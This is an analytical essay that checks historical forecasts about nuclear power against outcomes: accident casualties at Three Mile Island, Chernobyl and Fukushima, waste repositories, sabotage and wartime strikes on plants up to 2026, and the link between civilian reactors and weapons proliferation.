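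The containment at Three Mile Island held, and most of the radioactive iodine stayed dissolved in water inside the plant, so only about 15 curies of iodine-131 escaped. A 1957 fire at Windscale, a British military reactor without a containment, released about 20,000 curies, and Chernobyl released nearly 50 million. For the Windscale fire, Bodansky (2004) gives a projection of 260 thyroid cancers, 13 of them fatal, and seven other deaths or hereditary effects.

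### Chernobyl

Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl explosion. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within months. No member of the public died of radiation sickness, although Pripyat, a town of almost 50,000 people, was three kilometres away and the authorities took a day and a half to evacuate it. The release was close to the size Sandia had assumed, but the heat of the fire carried much of it high into the air, and the densest part of the first plume missed the town.

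Children fared worse after Chernobyl. Iodine-131 settled on pasture, cows passed it into their milk, and it collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk. Soviet officials were slow to stop them from drinking it. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed nearly 7,000 thyroid cancers among people in the affected regions who had been under 18 at the time of the accident, and 15 of these patients had died. By 2015 the total was about 19,000 cases. Many would have occurred anyway or came to light only through screening, and the UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, attributes about a quarter of the cases to the accident.

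WASH-1400 had anticipated this fairly well. It predicted that thyroid growths would be the only delayed effect large enough to notice, and that officials would have to monitor milk over a wide area. It underestimated how well treatment would work, assuming that 10 percent of the malignant growths would be fatal.

All other cancer deaths from Chernobyl are projections, and the highest of four well-known ones from 2005 and 2006 is about fifteen times the lowest. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) also included people in less contaminated districts. Elisabeth Cardis and other cancer epidemiologists estimated deaths for all of Europe. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner estimated deaths worldwide in a report commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament.

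| Projection | Population | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | 600,000 most exposed people | up to 4,000 |
| WHO | The same, plus about 5 million in other contaminated districts | about 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | Europe, to 2065 | about 16,000 |
| Fairlie and Sumner | World | 30,000–60,000 |

Most of the difference comes from how many people each projection includes. On the linear model, tiny doses to hundreds of millions of people add up to more deaths than large doses to a few hundred thousand. Dose estimates also vary, because nobody measured what most Europeans received. The projected toll also depends on the assumed risk of death per sievert. Fairlie and Sumner started from an UNSCEAR estimate of 600,000 person-sieverts, which gives 30,000 deaths at 5 percent per sievert and 60,000 at 10 percent.

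Europeans outside the Soviet Union received a little over half of that collective dose, about 320,000 person-sieverts. Averaged over roughly 500 million people, that was about 0.6 millisieverts each, less than a year of natural background radiation. The projection for them is 320,000 × 0.05 = 16,000 deaths. But about 100 million of these people will die of cancers with other causes, so the projected deaths would add only 0.016 percent. Chance alone would make a total that size vary by about 10,000 either way, and changes in smoking and medical care move it by millions. Health records therefore can't show whether 16,000 extra deaths, spread over decades, happened.

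In the worst case in WASH-1400, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, cancer deaths among 10 million people would rise by 9 percent. The Commission doubted that statisticians could measure even this much larger effect, because normal rates vary so widely.

Some estimates are far higher. In a 2009 book, Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues attribute 985,000 deaths to Chernobyl by 2004, mainly by comparing death rates in more and less contaminated regions. This method has the same weakness as Sternglass's county comparisons, and the problem is worse here because death rates across the former Soviet Union rose and fell sharply in the 1990s for other reasons. Anyone who thinks low doses are harmless, on the other hand, can reject most of the 60,000. For scoring, the projections of 9,000 to 30,000 seem most reasonable to me because they apply the ordinary risk figures to most or all of the people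 exposed.

### Fukushima

The reactors at Fukushima released a much smaller share of their contents than Sandia had assumed. A large release in these studies meant about half of a reactor's caesium. UNSCEAR estimates that 1 to 3 percent of the caesium in Fukushima's three melted cores reached the air, and most of that blew out over the Pacific.

Nobody developed acute radiation sickness at Fukushima. UNSCEAR's 2021 report estimated that adults from the evacuated towns received an average of less than 6 millisieverts in the first year. UNSCEAR found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute to radiation, and it does not expect any future increase in cancer to be detectable. Ultrasound screening of about 300,000 young people found more than 200 thyroid cancers, but UNSCEAR attributes them to the sensitivity of the screening, because thyroid doses were far lower than at Chernobyl.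 In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer.

The evacuation did much more harm. More than 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during it or soon afterwards, some after hours on buses without medical care. Fukushima Prefecture has since recognised about 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", which include deaths from interrupted treatment, exhaustion and suicide. The earthquake and tsunami alone caused some of these deaths. But neighbouring Miyagi lost about six times as many people to the tsunami itself, yet recognised fewer than half as many disaster-related deaths, so the nuclear evacuation probably caused most of Fukushima's.

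Staying would also have been risky. UNSCEAR estimated that leaving spared adults up to about 50 millisieverts in the first year. If all of the roughly 160,000 people who left had avoided that much, the evacuation would have prevented a projected 160,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 400 deaths. Most avoided far less, although those who stayed away for years also avoided some later exposure. The evacuation therefore seems to have caused more deaths than it prevented. Officials did not know that in March 2011, when the reactors were still out of control and a change of wind could have made the doses much larger. Even so, they could have let frail patients shelter where they were until proper transport arrived.

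### Homes, land and money

Both sides argued mainly about deaths and gave too little weight to other harms. The official studies estimated lost land and property, but Lochbaum's table of Sandia's results lists only deaths, injuries and cancers. WASH-1400 treated evacuation as an expense and a way to reduce radiation doses, but did not account for deaths that the evacuation itself might cause.

The authorities moved about 116,000 people away from Chernobyl in 1986 and more than 200,000 later. The Chernobyl Forum judged the accident's effect on mental health to be its largest public health problem. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but about 140,000 people left.

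WASH-1400 estimated that people would have to leave an area of at most 290 square miles. The zone within 30 kilometres of Chernobyl covers about 1,100, and Japan's evacuation orders covered about 440. Part of the gap is due to policy. WASH-1400 assumed that people could stay in urban areas unless they would receive more than 250 millisieverts over 30 years, while Japan moved people who might receive 20 in a single year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had calculated that lowering the limit from 250 to 100 millisieverts would make the evacuated area two and a half times larger and prevent only about 10 percent of the delayed cancers.

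The costs were also higher than the promoters suggested. WASH-1400 predicted that 99 percent of core melts would cause less than 4 billion dollars of damage, and that the worst would cause 14 billion (about 70 billion in 2016 prices). In 2016 the Japanese government estimated Fukushima's compensation, decontamination and waste storage at about 120 billion. Dismantling the plant would take the total to nearly 190 billion. Belarus alone put its losses from Chernobyl at 235 billion dollars over 30 years. Lochbaum cites a 1990 newspaper report that the accident had cost the Soviet Union more than three times the economic benefit of all its other nuclear plants.

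Three Mile Island did almost no damage outside the plant, as WASH-1400 had predicted for a typical meltdown. But the study's damage estimate of under a million dollars excluded the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity. The owners lost a nearly new reactor, and the cleanup took 14 years and about a billion dollars.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed comparing the risks and benefits of all technologies on one scale. Wellock reports that, by Starr's calculations, nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology. The usual scale now is deaths per terawatt-hour, which is a billion kilowatt-hours, or about six or seven weeks' output from a large reactor. The figures below for coal, gas, wind and solar, and the first one for nuclear power, are from the research site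 Our World in Data. Its nuclear figure includes Fukushima's evacuation deaths but only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. Each of the other nuclear figures is a projection of Chernobyl's deaths plus the 2,300 deaths at Fukushima, divided by the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have produced worldwide.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
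| Solar | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, Our World in Data | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, with 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, with 16,000 | 0.2 |
| Nuclear, with 60,000 | 0.6 |

Almost all the deaths attributed to coal are projections based on air pollution, so the lower rows for nuclear power, which also use projections, make the fairer comparison. Even with the highest Chernobyl figure, nuclear power has killed about a fifth as many people per unit of electricity as gas and a fortieth as many as coal. But its death rate is level with those of wind and solar only in the first nuclear row, and is several times higher than theirs if Chernobyl caused 16,000 deaths.

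An average also depends heavily on whether the worst accident has happened yet. Hydroelectric power has killed about 1.3 people per terawatt-hour, nearly all of them when the Banqiao dam and others near it failed in China in 1975. By one common estimate, those failures killed 171,000 people. An average calculated a year earlier would have made dams look much safer.

The same could be true of reactors. Suppose an accident that kills 100,000 people, Sandia's peak estimate for Salem, happens once in a million reactor-years, a thousand times as often as the NRC estimated. There would be only a 2 percent chance of having seen one in the 21,000 reactor-years to date, so the record can't rule this out. Such accidents would cause an average of 0.1 deaths per reactor-year. Since a large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, that would add only about 0.01 deaths per terawatt-hour. The comparison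 with coal would therefore hold even if the NRC's estimate were a thousand times too low.

The average may not be the right thing to compare. In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, proposed a limit on how often accidents of each size should be allowed to happen. Wellock writes that Farmer made the limit stricter for the largest accidents because he believed that people mind one large accident more than many small ones. Someone who shares that preference can accept every figure in the table and still object to reactors near large cities.

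## What became of the fears about waste, sabotage and war?

Reactors have run long enough to test forecasts about meltdowns, but forecasts about waste, theft and war are harder to settle. This is because spent fuel stays dangerous for far longer than anyone has stored it, and because thefts and attacks depend on people's decisions.

### Has the waste hurt anyone?

Spent fuel comes out of a reactor as solid ceramic pellets in metal tubes. It cools under water for several years, and operators can then move it to dry casks, which are heavy steel or concrete containers that need no pumps. American utilities have used dry casks since 1986. Stored commercial fuel is not known to have injured a member of the public in any country. Some pools have leaked slightly radioactive water into the ground, but the doses to neighbours were negligible.

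The main danger at a spent fuel pool is fire. If a crowded pool lost its water, the newest fuel could heat up until its cladding burned. The fire could release radioactive caesium, and a pool can hold more of it than a reactor core. No pool has burned, though officials feared in 2011 that one at Fukushima would.

Waste from making weapons has a much worse record. Much of it was liquid, left over from dissolving fuel to extract plutonium. At Hanford in Washington State, about a third of the 177 underground tanks have leaked or probably have. The Soviet plant at Mayak dumped liquid waste into the Techa River from 1949 to 1956, and people downstream drank the water. Researchers who followed them found extra cancers and attributed more than half of the group's leukaemia deaths to the radiation. A waste tank at Mayak exploded in 1957 and forced more than 10,000 people to move. These cases show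 that radioactive waste can kill, but they are poor evidence about solid fuel in casks.

### The search for a permanent site

In 1970 the AEC chose an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, for a waste repository. Geologists objected that the area was full of drill holes and that a neighbouring mine had lost a large volume of water underground. The AEC gave up the site in 1972. A British royal commission under the physicist Brian Flowers advised in 1976 against a large nuclear programme until somebody had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that there was a safe way to contain long-lived waste.

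A 1982 law then committed the US government to start taking utilities' spent fuel by 31 January 1998. Congress narrowed the search for a permanent site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987 and overrode the state's veto in 2002, but the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. The government has paid utilities more than 10 billion dollars in damages for missing its deadline. The country still has no permanent site for about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

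Finland also started planning in the early 1980s and aimed to open a repository in about 2020. It granted the operating licence in October 2026. The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva, the company in charge, has given no start date and can't begin until the regulator has inspected the facility. It plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year and to finish in the 2120s. Sweden began building a similar repository in January 2025.

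The warning that nobody would find a site has been right about the United States for half a century but wrong about Finland, where the local council had the right to refuse the repository and voted to accept it. No country, including Finland, has yet permanently buried any commercial spent fuel. Cohen blamed activists for the delay, but he was only partly right. Politics did stop Yucca Mountain, while the site at Lyons failed because the ground was unsuitable.

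### Will it leak?

Any container fails eventually, so a useful forecast has to include when it will leak and how much. Posiva's copper canisters will sit in clay about 430 metres down and are meant to isolate the fuel for at least 100,000 years. For the first several thousand years, Finnish rules cap the most exposed people's dose at 0.1 millisieverts a year, less than a quarter of the lowest natural background dose in Illinois.

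Researchers in Stockholm argued that the canisters' copper corrodes in oxygen-free water faster than the designers assumed. Because of these doubts, a Swedish court advised in 2018 against licensing Sweden's repository, which uses the same design, but the government approved it in 2022. The Finnish regulator accepts the design, though Posiva must submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years.

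Evidence over a longer period comes from Oklo in Gabon, where uranium deposits sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago. The plutonium and many of the fission products hardly moved before they decayed. This is encouraging, but geologists can study Oklo only because it survived, and a deposit that washed away would have left nothing to find.

Two underground sites have already done worse than their operators promised:

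- **Asse.** Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste into this old salt mine in Germany. It was civilian waste, since Germany has no weapons programme. In 1979 Hans-Helge Jürgens, a local critic, warned that the mine was unstable and could flood. Salt water has seeped in since 1988, at about 12 cubic metres a day, and some of it has picked up caesium. A 2013 law requires the operator to take the waste out again. Nobody has found harm to the neighbours.
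- **The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant.** This New Mexico repository takes only weapons waste. Federal rules require it to contain the waste for 10,000 years, and it had a release in its fifteenth. In February 2014 a drum burst because staff at Los Alamos had packed it with an organic cat litter instead of a mineral one, and the litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. A little plutonium and americium reached the surface, about twenty workers received very small doses, and the plant stopped accepting waste for nearly three years.

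Neither failure is strong evidence about how a sealed spent fuel repository will behave. Asse was a worked-out mine that had not been dug to hold waste, and the drum burst while the New Mexico site was still open. But Jürgens's warning was specific, and it came nine years before water entered the mine. The burst drum shows that a safety case built on geology can miss an ordinary packing mistake.

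### Theft and sabotage

In the early 1970s, Theodore Taylor, who had designed nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, began warning that somebody might steal the material for one. In *Nuclear Theft* (1974), he and the lawyer Mason Willrich argued that a small group could make a crude bomb from stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They had in mind the industry the government then expected, in which companies would separate tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel each year and ship it around the country for reuse.

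Taylor's warning applied if safeguards stayed weak, and they improved somewhat. American regulators required more guards and barriers, and the United States gave up commercial plutonium recycling in the late 1970s, though France, Britain and Japan continued. Unreprocessed spent fuel is a poor target for theft because it is heavy and lethally radioactive.

In the half-century since, no terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, and nobody has reported the theft of a bomb's worth of material from a power plant. Police have seized smaller amounts, including 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994. Most known cases trace back to research institutes and fuel plants in the former Soviet Union. But Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, has pointed out that nearly all the seized material came from places where nobody had noticed it was missing. The lack of reported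 thefts is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it seems.

Saboteurs have attacked nuclear plants several times, mostly before the reactors started up. Basque separatists killed workers with bombs at Lemóniz in Spain in the late 1970s. In 1982 an activist fired rockets at the unfinished Superphénix reactor in France, and an anti-apartheid fighter bombed Koeberg in South Africa. At Belgium's Doel plant in 2014, someone wrecked a running turbine by draining its oil, and investigators never identified who did it. None of these attacks released radioactivity.

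Regulators can test a plant's defences without waiting for an attack. In the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staged mock assaults in which the attackers got far enough to threaten the core at nearly half the plants, even though the guards knew the date in advance. The critics were right that many plants were vulnerable, but regulators can't learn from a drill how often people will attack.

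### Reactors in war

In 1967 a Florida man named Paul Siegel objected to a planned reactor at Turkey Point because Cuba might attack it. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with a rule that companies did not have to design their plants to withstand an attack by a foreign enemy.

The political scientist Bennett Ramberg argued in *Destruction of Nuclear Energy Facilities in War* (1980) that ordinary bombs could break a reactor open or cut off its cooling, and that a state might attack an enemy's reactors to contaminate its land. Over the next four decades, air forces bombed several reactors in the Middle East, but these were either unfinished or small research reactors.

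In March 2022, Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors no longer generate power, but their cooling pumps still need electricity. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its only remaining external power line and fell back on diesel generators for the 28th time since the war began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Staff turned off pumps and heating to save diesel, and had enough for more than ten days. The plant's Russian-controlled management said the line came back on 5 December after a brief truce for repairs, according to New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026).

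The cores at Fukushima melted because the plant lost outside power and then its generators. Zaporizhzhia has a wider safety margin because its reactors have been off since 2022 and their decay heat is well under 1 percent of what it was just after shutdown. The staff are in more immediate danger. Katola (2026) reports in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed the electrician's death but did not name the attacker.

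A drone with an explosive warhead hit the steel shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor on 14 February 2025. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The drone tore a hole in the roof, and insulation inside smouldered for about three weeks. Radiation outside stayed normal, but the IAEA concluded in December 2025 that the shelter could no longer confine radioactive material as intended. *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (Kitsell, 2025) reports that a strike on a substation also cut power to the shelter for three hours on 1 October 2025. In August 2025, a Ukrainian drone shot down near Russia's Kursk plant damaged a transformer, forcing one reactor to halve its output.

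The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, brought fighting close to operating reactors, which are far more dangerous than ones that have been shut down. In March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr in Iran, the IAEA confirmed (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). Iran told the IAEA that a fragment from a later strike had killed a guard. Another strike landed 75 metres from the site's perimeter, according to the agency's analysis of satellite images (Al-Monitor, 2026). None of these strikes damaged the reactor. In July an Iranian official accused the United States of hitting the perimeter, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the next day that the agency had not confirmed any direct attack on the plant (Xinhua, *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear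 power plants unacceptable*, 2026).

On 17 May 2026 a drone hit the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates and set fire to a generator outside the inner perimeter. One of the four reactors had to rely on emergency diesel generators until outside power returned a short time later, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). Nobody was hurt and radiation stayed normal, but the IAEA (2026) called the strike "a serious compromise of nuclear safety". Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"* reports that the Emirates blamed pro-Iran militants in Iraq. If they were responsible, a militia can now carry out the kind of attack that Ramberg expected from air forces.

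Ramberg was right that wars would reach nuclear plants and that the plants' supporting equipment would be a weak point. But no attack on a nuclear power plant has yet caused a radioactive release that harmed the public, and there is no good evidence that any of the attackers wanted to cause one.

### What a clean record is worth

If a repository leaks at a constant rate of *r* per year, the chance of 40 years without a leak is *e*^(−40*r*). That chance falls to 5 percent when 40*r* is about 3, so *r* is about 0.075, or one leak every 13 years. Forty years without a leak would therefore rule out only rates higher than that, at the usual 95 percent confidence.

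Adding more sites helps little. A hundred repositories with 40 leak-free years each would lower the upper limit on the leak rate to one per 1,300 years at each site, which still allows up to about 75 leaks per site over 100,000 years. Showing that a site has less than a 10 percent chance of leaking in 100,000 years would take almost three million leak-free site-years. Even that understates the evidence needed, because metal corrodes and old canisters are more likely to fail than new ones. Confidence in a repository has to come from chemistry and geology, so the dispute over copper matters more than how many decades pass without a leak.

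War and theft pose a different difficulty because their rates change over time. By the end of 2021, the world's reactors had run for about 19,000 reactor-years without an army capturing a working plant. Nearly all of that time was in countries at peace, so this record barely tests warnings about war. Attackers also adapt. For example, cheap long-range drones have brought plants within reach of groups that could not have bombed one in 1980.

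Near misses provide more evidence. If each of Zaporizhzhia's 28 losses of outside power had carried a 10 percent chance of damaging fuel, the plant would still have had about a 5 percent chance of getting through all of them unharmed, so the count alone can't rule out a risk that large. The number of working generators, the amount of diesel in the tanks and the low decay heat are better reasons to think the risk is much lower, and an engineer can check all three.

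Until there is an outcome to score, critics should judge a warning like Ramberg's by whether its mechanism is physically sound, whether the conditions it depends on are becoming more common, and whether its early steps have already happened somewhere. In 2021, his warning was 41 years old and no army had captured or shelled a working nuclear power plant, so it would have looked like a false alarm if judged on outcomes alone.

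## Did nuclear power spread nuclear weapons?

The spread of weapons also depends on people's decisions, but here the warnings can be checked against what happened. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and historians know roughly how each got its first bomb. Critics warned that civilian nuclear technology would help some states towards a bomb, and it has done so several times. Forecasters also warned that nuclear-armed states would multiply, but their estimates were much too high.

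### What power plants and bombs have in common

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the power industry knows how to make both. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Most power reactors need around 4 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 90. Enrichment plants raise the share by removing the heavier uranium-238, now usually with fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges.

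Most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium comes at the start. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. Reaching 60 percent means removing another 163, and going from there to 90 percent, which is bomb grade, means removing only four more. The effort isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but by the industry's standard formula, a plant has done about three-quarters of the work when it reaches 4 percent and more than 98 percent when it reaches 60 percent.

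Any reactor that burns uranium produces plutonium, but a bomb-maker first has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. In 1980, Amory Lovins and his co-writers wrote in Foreign Affairs that power reactors were making about 30 tons of plutonium a year, enough for some 10,000 bombs. Defenders of the industry said this plutonium was too impure for good weapons. Lovins and his co-writers replied that a government could make equally powerful bombs from it with a more sophisticated design.

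Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, adds some less tangible links between nuclear power and weapons. A power programme trains physicists and engineers and creates a bureaucracy that may later lobby for a bomb. It also gives a government political cover to buy an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which it can say is for reactor fuel.

### What people predicted

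Albert Wohlstetter, an American military strategist, made the best-known argument that civilian nuclear power could provide cover for a weapons program in "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", an article from the winter of 1976–77. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Some exporters thought this right included reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Wohlstetter mocked this as a right to "Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Plutonium" (quoted in Lewis 2009). He worried that a country could separate plutonium under inspection, supposedly for peaceful use, and come very close to a bomb before it broke any promise. Inspectors might then notice the final step only days before it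 was complete.

Lovins and his co-writers acknowledged a debt to Wohlstetter but went much further, calling nuclear power "the main driving force behind proliferation" and seeking to abolish it, not just reprocessing. Others had objected that power reactors were only one of about eight routes to a bomb, so blocking them was like plugging one hole in a dike. Lovins and his co-writers answered that "the other holes were made by the same drill". Without nuclear power, they argued, hardly anyone would have an innocent reason to mine uranium or buy reactor-grade graphite, so a state that tried would reveal its intentions. They granted that a determined government could still get a bomb.

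The most famous forecast of how many countries would have nuclear weapons was part of an argument for a ban on nuclear tests and had nothing to do with power plants. President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful" in getting a ban, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then spoke of the possibility of 15, 20 or 25 during the 1970s.

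### How five countries went about it

**India.** The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. India separated the plutonium in its own plant and called the test a peaceful explosion. India's power reactors contributed no material to the test, but Miller notes that India had used its energy programme to justify building the plants that gave it bomb material. According to Foreign Affairs, the American and Canadian governments had known about the bomb work for a decade and had done little more than object quietly.

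**Pakistan.** Pakistan began its weapons programme in January 1972, eleven months before its first power reactor started up. It signed a contract for a French reprocessing plant, but France backed out in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan had another way to make material for a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power reactors, and in 1975 he took Urenco's centrifuge designs home. Pakistan's enrichment plant was military, but it used this civilian technology. The country's own power reactor contributed essentially nothing to the weapons programme. China also gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs in the early 1980s, according to Miller.

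**Iraq.** France sold Iraq a large research reactor, Osirak, which Israel bombed in June 1981 before it had started up or produced any plutonium. Two months later, in *Peddling Nuclear Power*, Lovins and Lovins (1981) wrote that Iraq had just disproved the idea that the atom's peaceful and military roles can be neatly separated. But Iraq got much closer to a bomb afterwards, without a power reactor, by secretly enriching uranium in dedicated plants. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, "preferably a power reactor", to be able to build a bomb by the 1990s. Miller thinks this judgement is partly why American intelligence missed what Iraq was doing. Iraq was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the programme's destruction.

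North Korea made its first plutonium in a reactor that it began building at Yongbyon in 1980 and did not declare to inspectors until 1992. Satellite pictures from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to its reactors. The Soviet Union had earlier provided a small research reactor and trained North Korean scientists. An international consortium began building a power reactor in North Korea in 2002 but stopped the following year, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Nearly all the material for its weapons came from plants built to produce it.

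The United States gave Iran civilian nuclear help from 1957 to 1979, according to the Rising Powers Initiative. German contractors began a power plant at Bushehr in 1975, and Russia finished it in 2011. Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use, so Bushehr has contributed no bomb material. The danger comes from enrichment. Iran got centrifuge designs from Khan's smuggling network, hid its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow until outsiders exposed them, and said it was making fuel for power reactors.

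A 2015 agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 percent. The United States left it in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 percent, which no power reactor needs. The IAEA estimated in June 2025 that Iran had about 440 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants that month, and Iran then shut inspectors out of them. At the end of 2025 the inspectors still could not account for the stockpile. War broke out again in February 2026. As of December 2026, Iran is not known to have built a bomb.

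None of these five countries got its bomb material from power reactors. France did, and Miller describes how officials there chose a type of reactor that could make both electricity and weapons plutonium. South Africa used its energy programme to justify the enrichment plant that later made uranium for its bombs. *Proliferation an Old Concern Renewed*, an article published in Resources during the period, had singled out South Africa's new enrichment method as a sign that smaller and cheaper plants might soon be possible.

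### Does civilian nuclear power make weapons more likely?

Case histories can show that civilian help mattered, but not whether countries that get it build bombs more often than others. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested this using more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another peaceful nuclear technology, materials or training. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann found the effect even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists.

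Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries with their own power reactors are more likely to seek weapons. Twenty-eight countries ran or were building power reactors between 1945 and 2009 and never sought a bomb. Of the 17 countries that did seek one from 1954 on, ten had an energy programme at some point during the effort. But only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan started the energy programme before seeking a bomb, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running by then.

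Miller then compared the chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year from 1954 to 2000:

| Country's situation that year | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 592 | 1 |
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 5,606 | 14 |
| Reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 780 | 4 |
| Neither | 0.20% | 5,418 | 11 |

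The last column is the product of the two before it, and it shows how little data there is. The first row contains only one programme, Argentina's. If Pakistan's reactor had started up a year earlier, that row would have had two programmes and a rate of 0.34 percent, higher than the rate for countries without a running reactor.

Rich industrial countries are more able to build both power plants and bombs, so Miller also adjusted for wealth and industry. After that adjustment, countries with a reactor running or under construction had 40 percent higher odds of seeking a bomb, a difference well within the range of chance. Countries with a basic industrial base had about seven times the odds of those without one. In seven of his nine statistical models, power programmes were associated with a lower likelihood of weapons, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine. With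 only 15 programmes to study, these results are stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

Once they tried, countries with energy programmes were also about as likely to get the bomb as those without. Four of nine succeeded, compared with three of eight. A single classification affects this comparison too. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy programme, since construction of its power reactor had stopped before it got the bomb. Counting it as having one changes the success rates to 50 and 29 percent, which looks like good evidence for the critics. But in two other published lists of weapons programmes, countries with power programmes have no clear advantage, however North Korea is classified.

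In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) complained that the start and end dates of weapons programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers in the field rarely check whether other dates would change their findings. Miller did check, which is a good reason to take his result seriously.

The definition of a civilian programme matters even more than the dates. Miller leaves out research reactors because he wants to know what happens when countries build power plants, but this excludes CIRUS, the reactor that mattered most in India. Counting only a country's own reactors also misses the help it can get towards a bomb from another country's civilian programme. Pakistan's centrifuge designs, for example, came from the Dutch power industry.

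Fuhrmann's wider definition includes more of these cases but has other problems. More than 20 countries in his data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor. A government that secretly wants a bomb also has good reason to sign such agreements, so the wish for a weapon may sometimes have led to the agreement rather than the reverse. Miller adds that testing whether nuclear knowledge in general leads to bombs is almost circular, since nobody can build a bomb without it.

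*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) replied to Fuhrmann. Kroenig's own research, as Miller summarises it, links proliferation to a much narrower category of help, namely enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. That fits the five cases better than either of the broader measures. Centrifuges were decisive in Pakistan and central in Iran, where the Bushehr reactor's only contribution to a bomb has been to provide an excuse.

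Miller's study found that the effects of nuclear power on proliferation roughly cancel out. Some supporters of nuclear power have claimed the study shows that reactors prevent proliferation, but WISE International's *Pro-nuclear environmentalists in denial about power/weapons connections* correctly objects that it does not. One of those supporters, Michael Shellenberger, has also argued that a power plant's weapons potential deters a country's enemies, according to NPEC's *Nuclear Power's Weapons Link*. In doing so, he concedes the technical overlap that critics had long pointed to.

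### The forecasts and the count

The table counts Israel from about 1967, India from its 1974 test and South Africa from about 1979.

| Date | Kennedy's figure | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| End of the 1970s | 15, 20 or 25 | 8 |
| 2026 | – | 9 |

Kennedy's total for 1975 was two to three times too high. Four states already had the bomb when he spoke, so counting only new ones is fairer. He expected 11 to 16 more by 1975 and there were three, so his forecast was about four or five times too high. In the more than sixty years since he spoke, six states have built nuclear weapons (China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and South Africa has given them up.

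Kennedy's warning was conditional on there being no test ban, and a treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, though France and China stayed out of it. His forecast shouldn't be counted as a complete miss, because he was trying to prevent the outcome he warned about. Still, the partial ban doesn't explain most of the gap between his warning and what happened, since a country could still test underground, as India did, or build a simple bomb without testing, as South Africa did.

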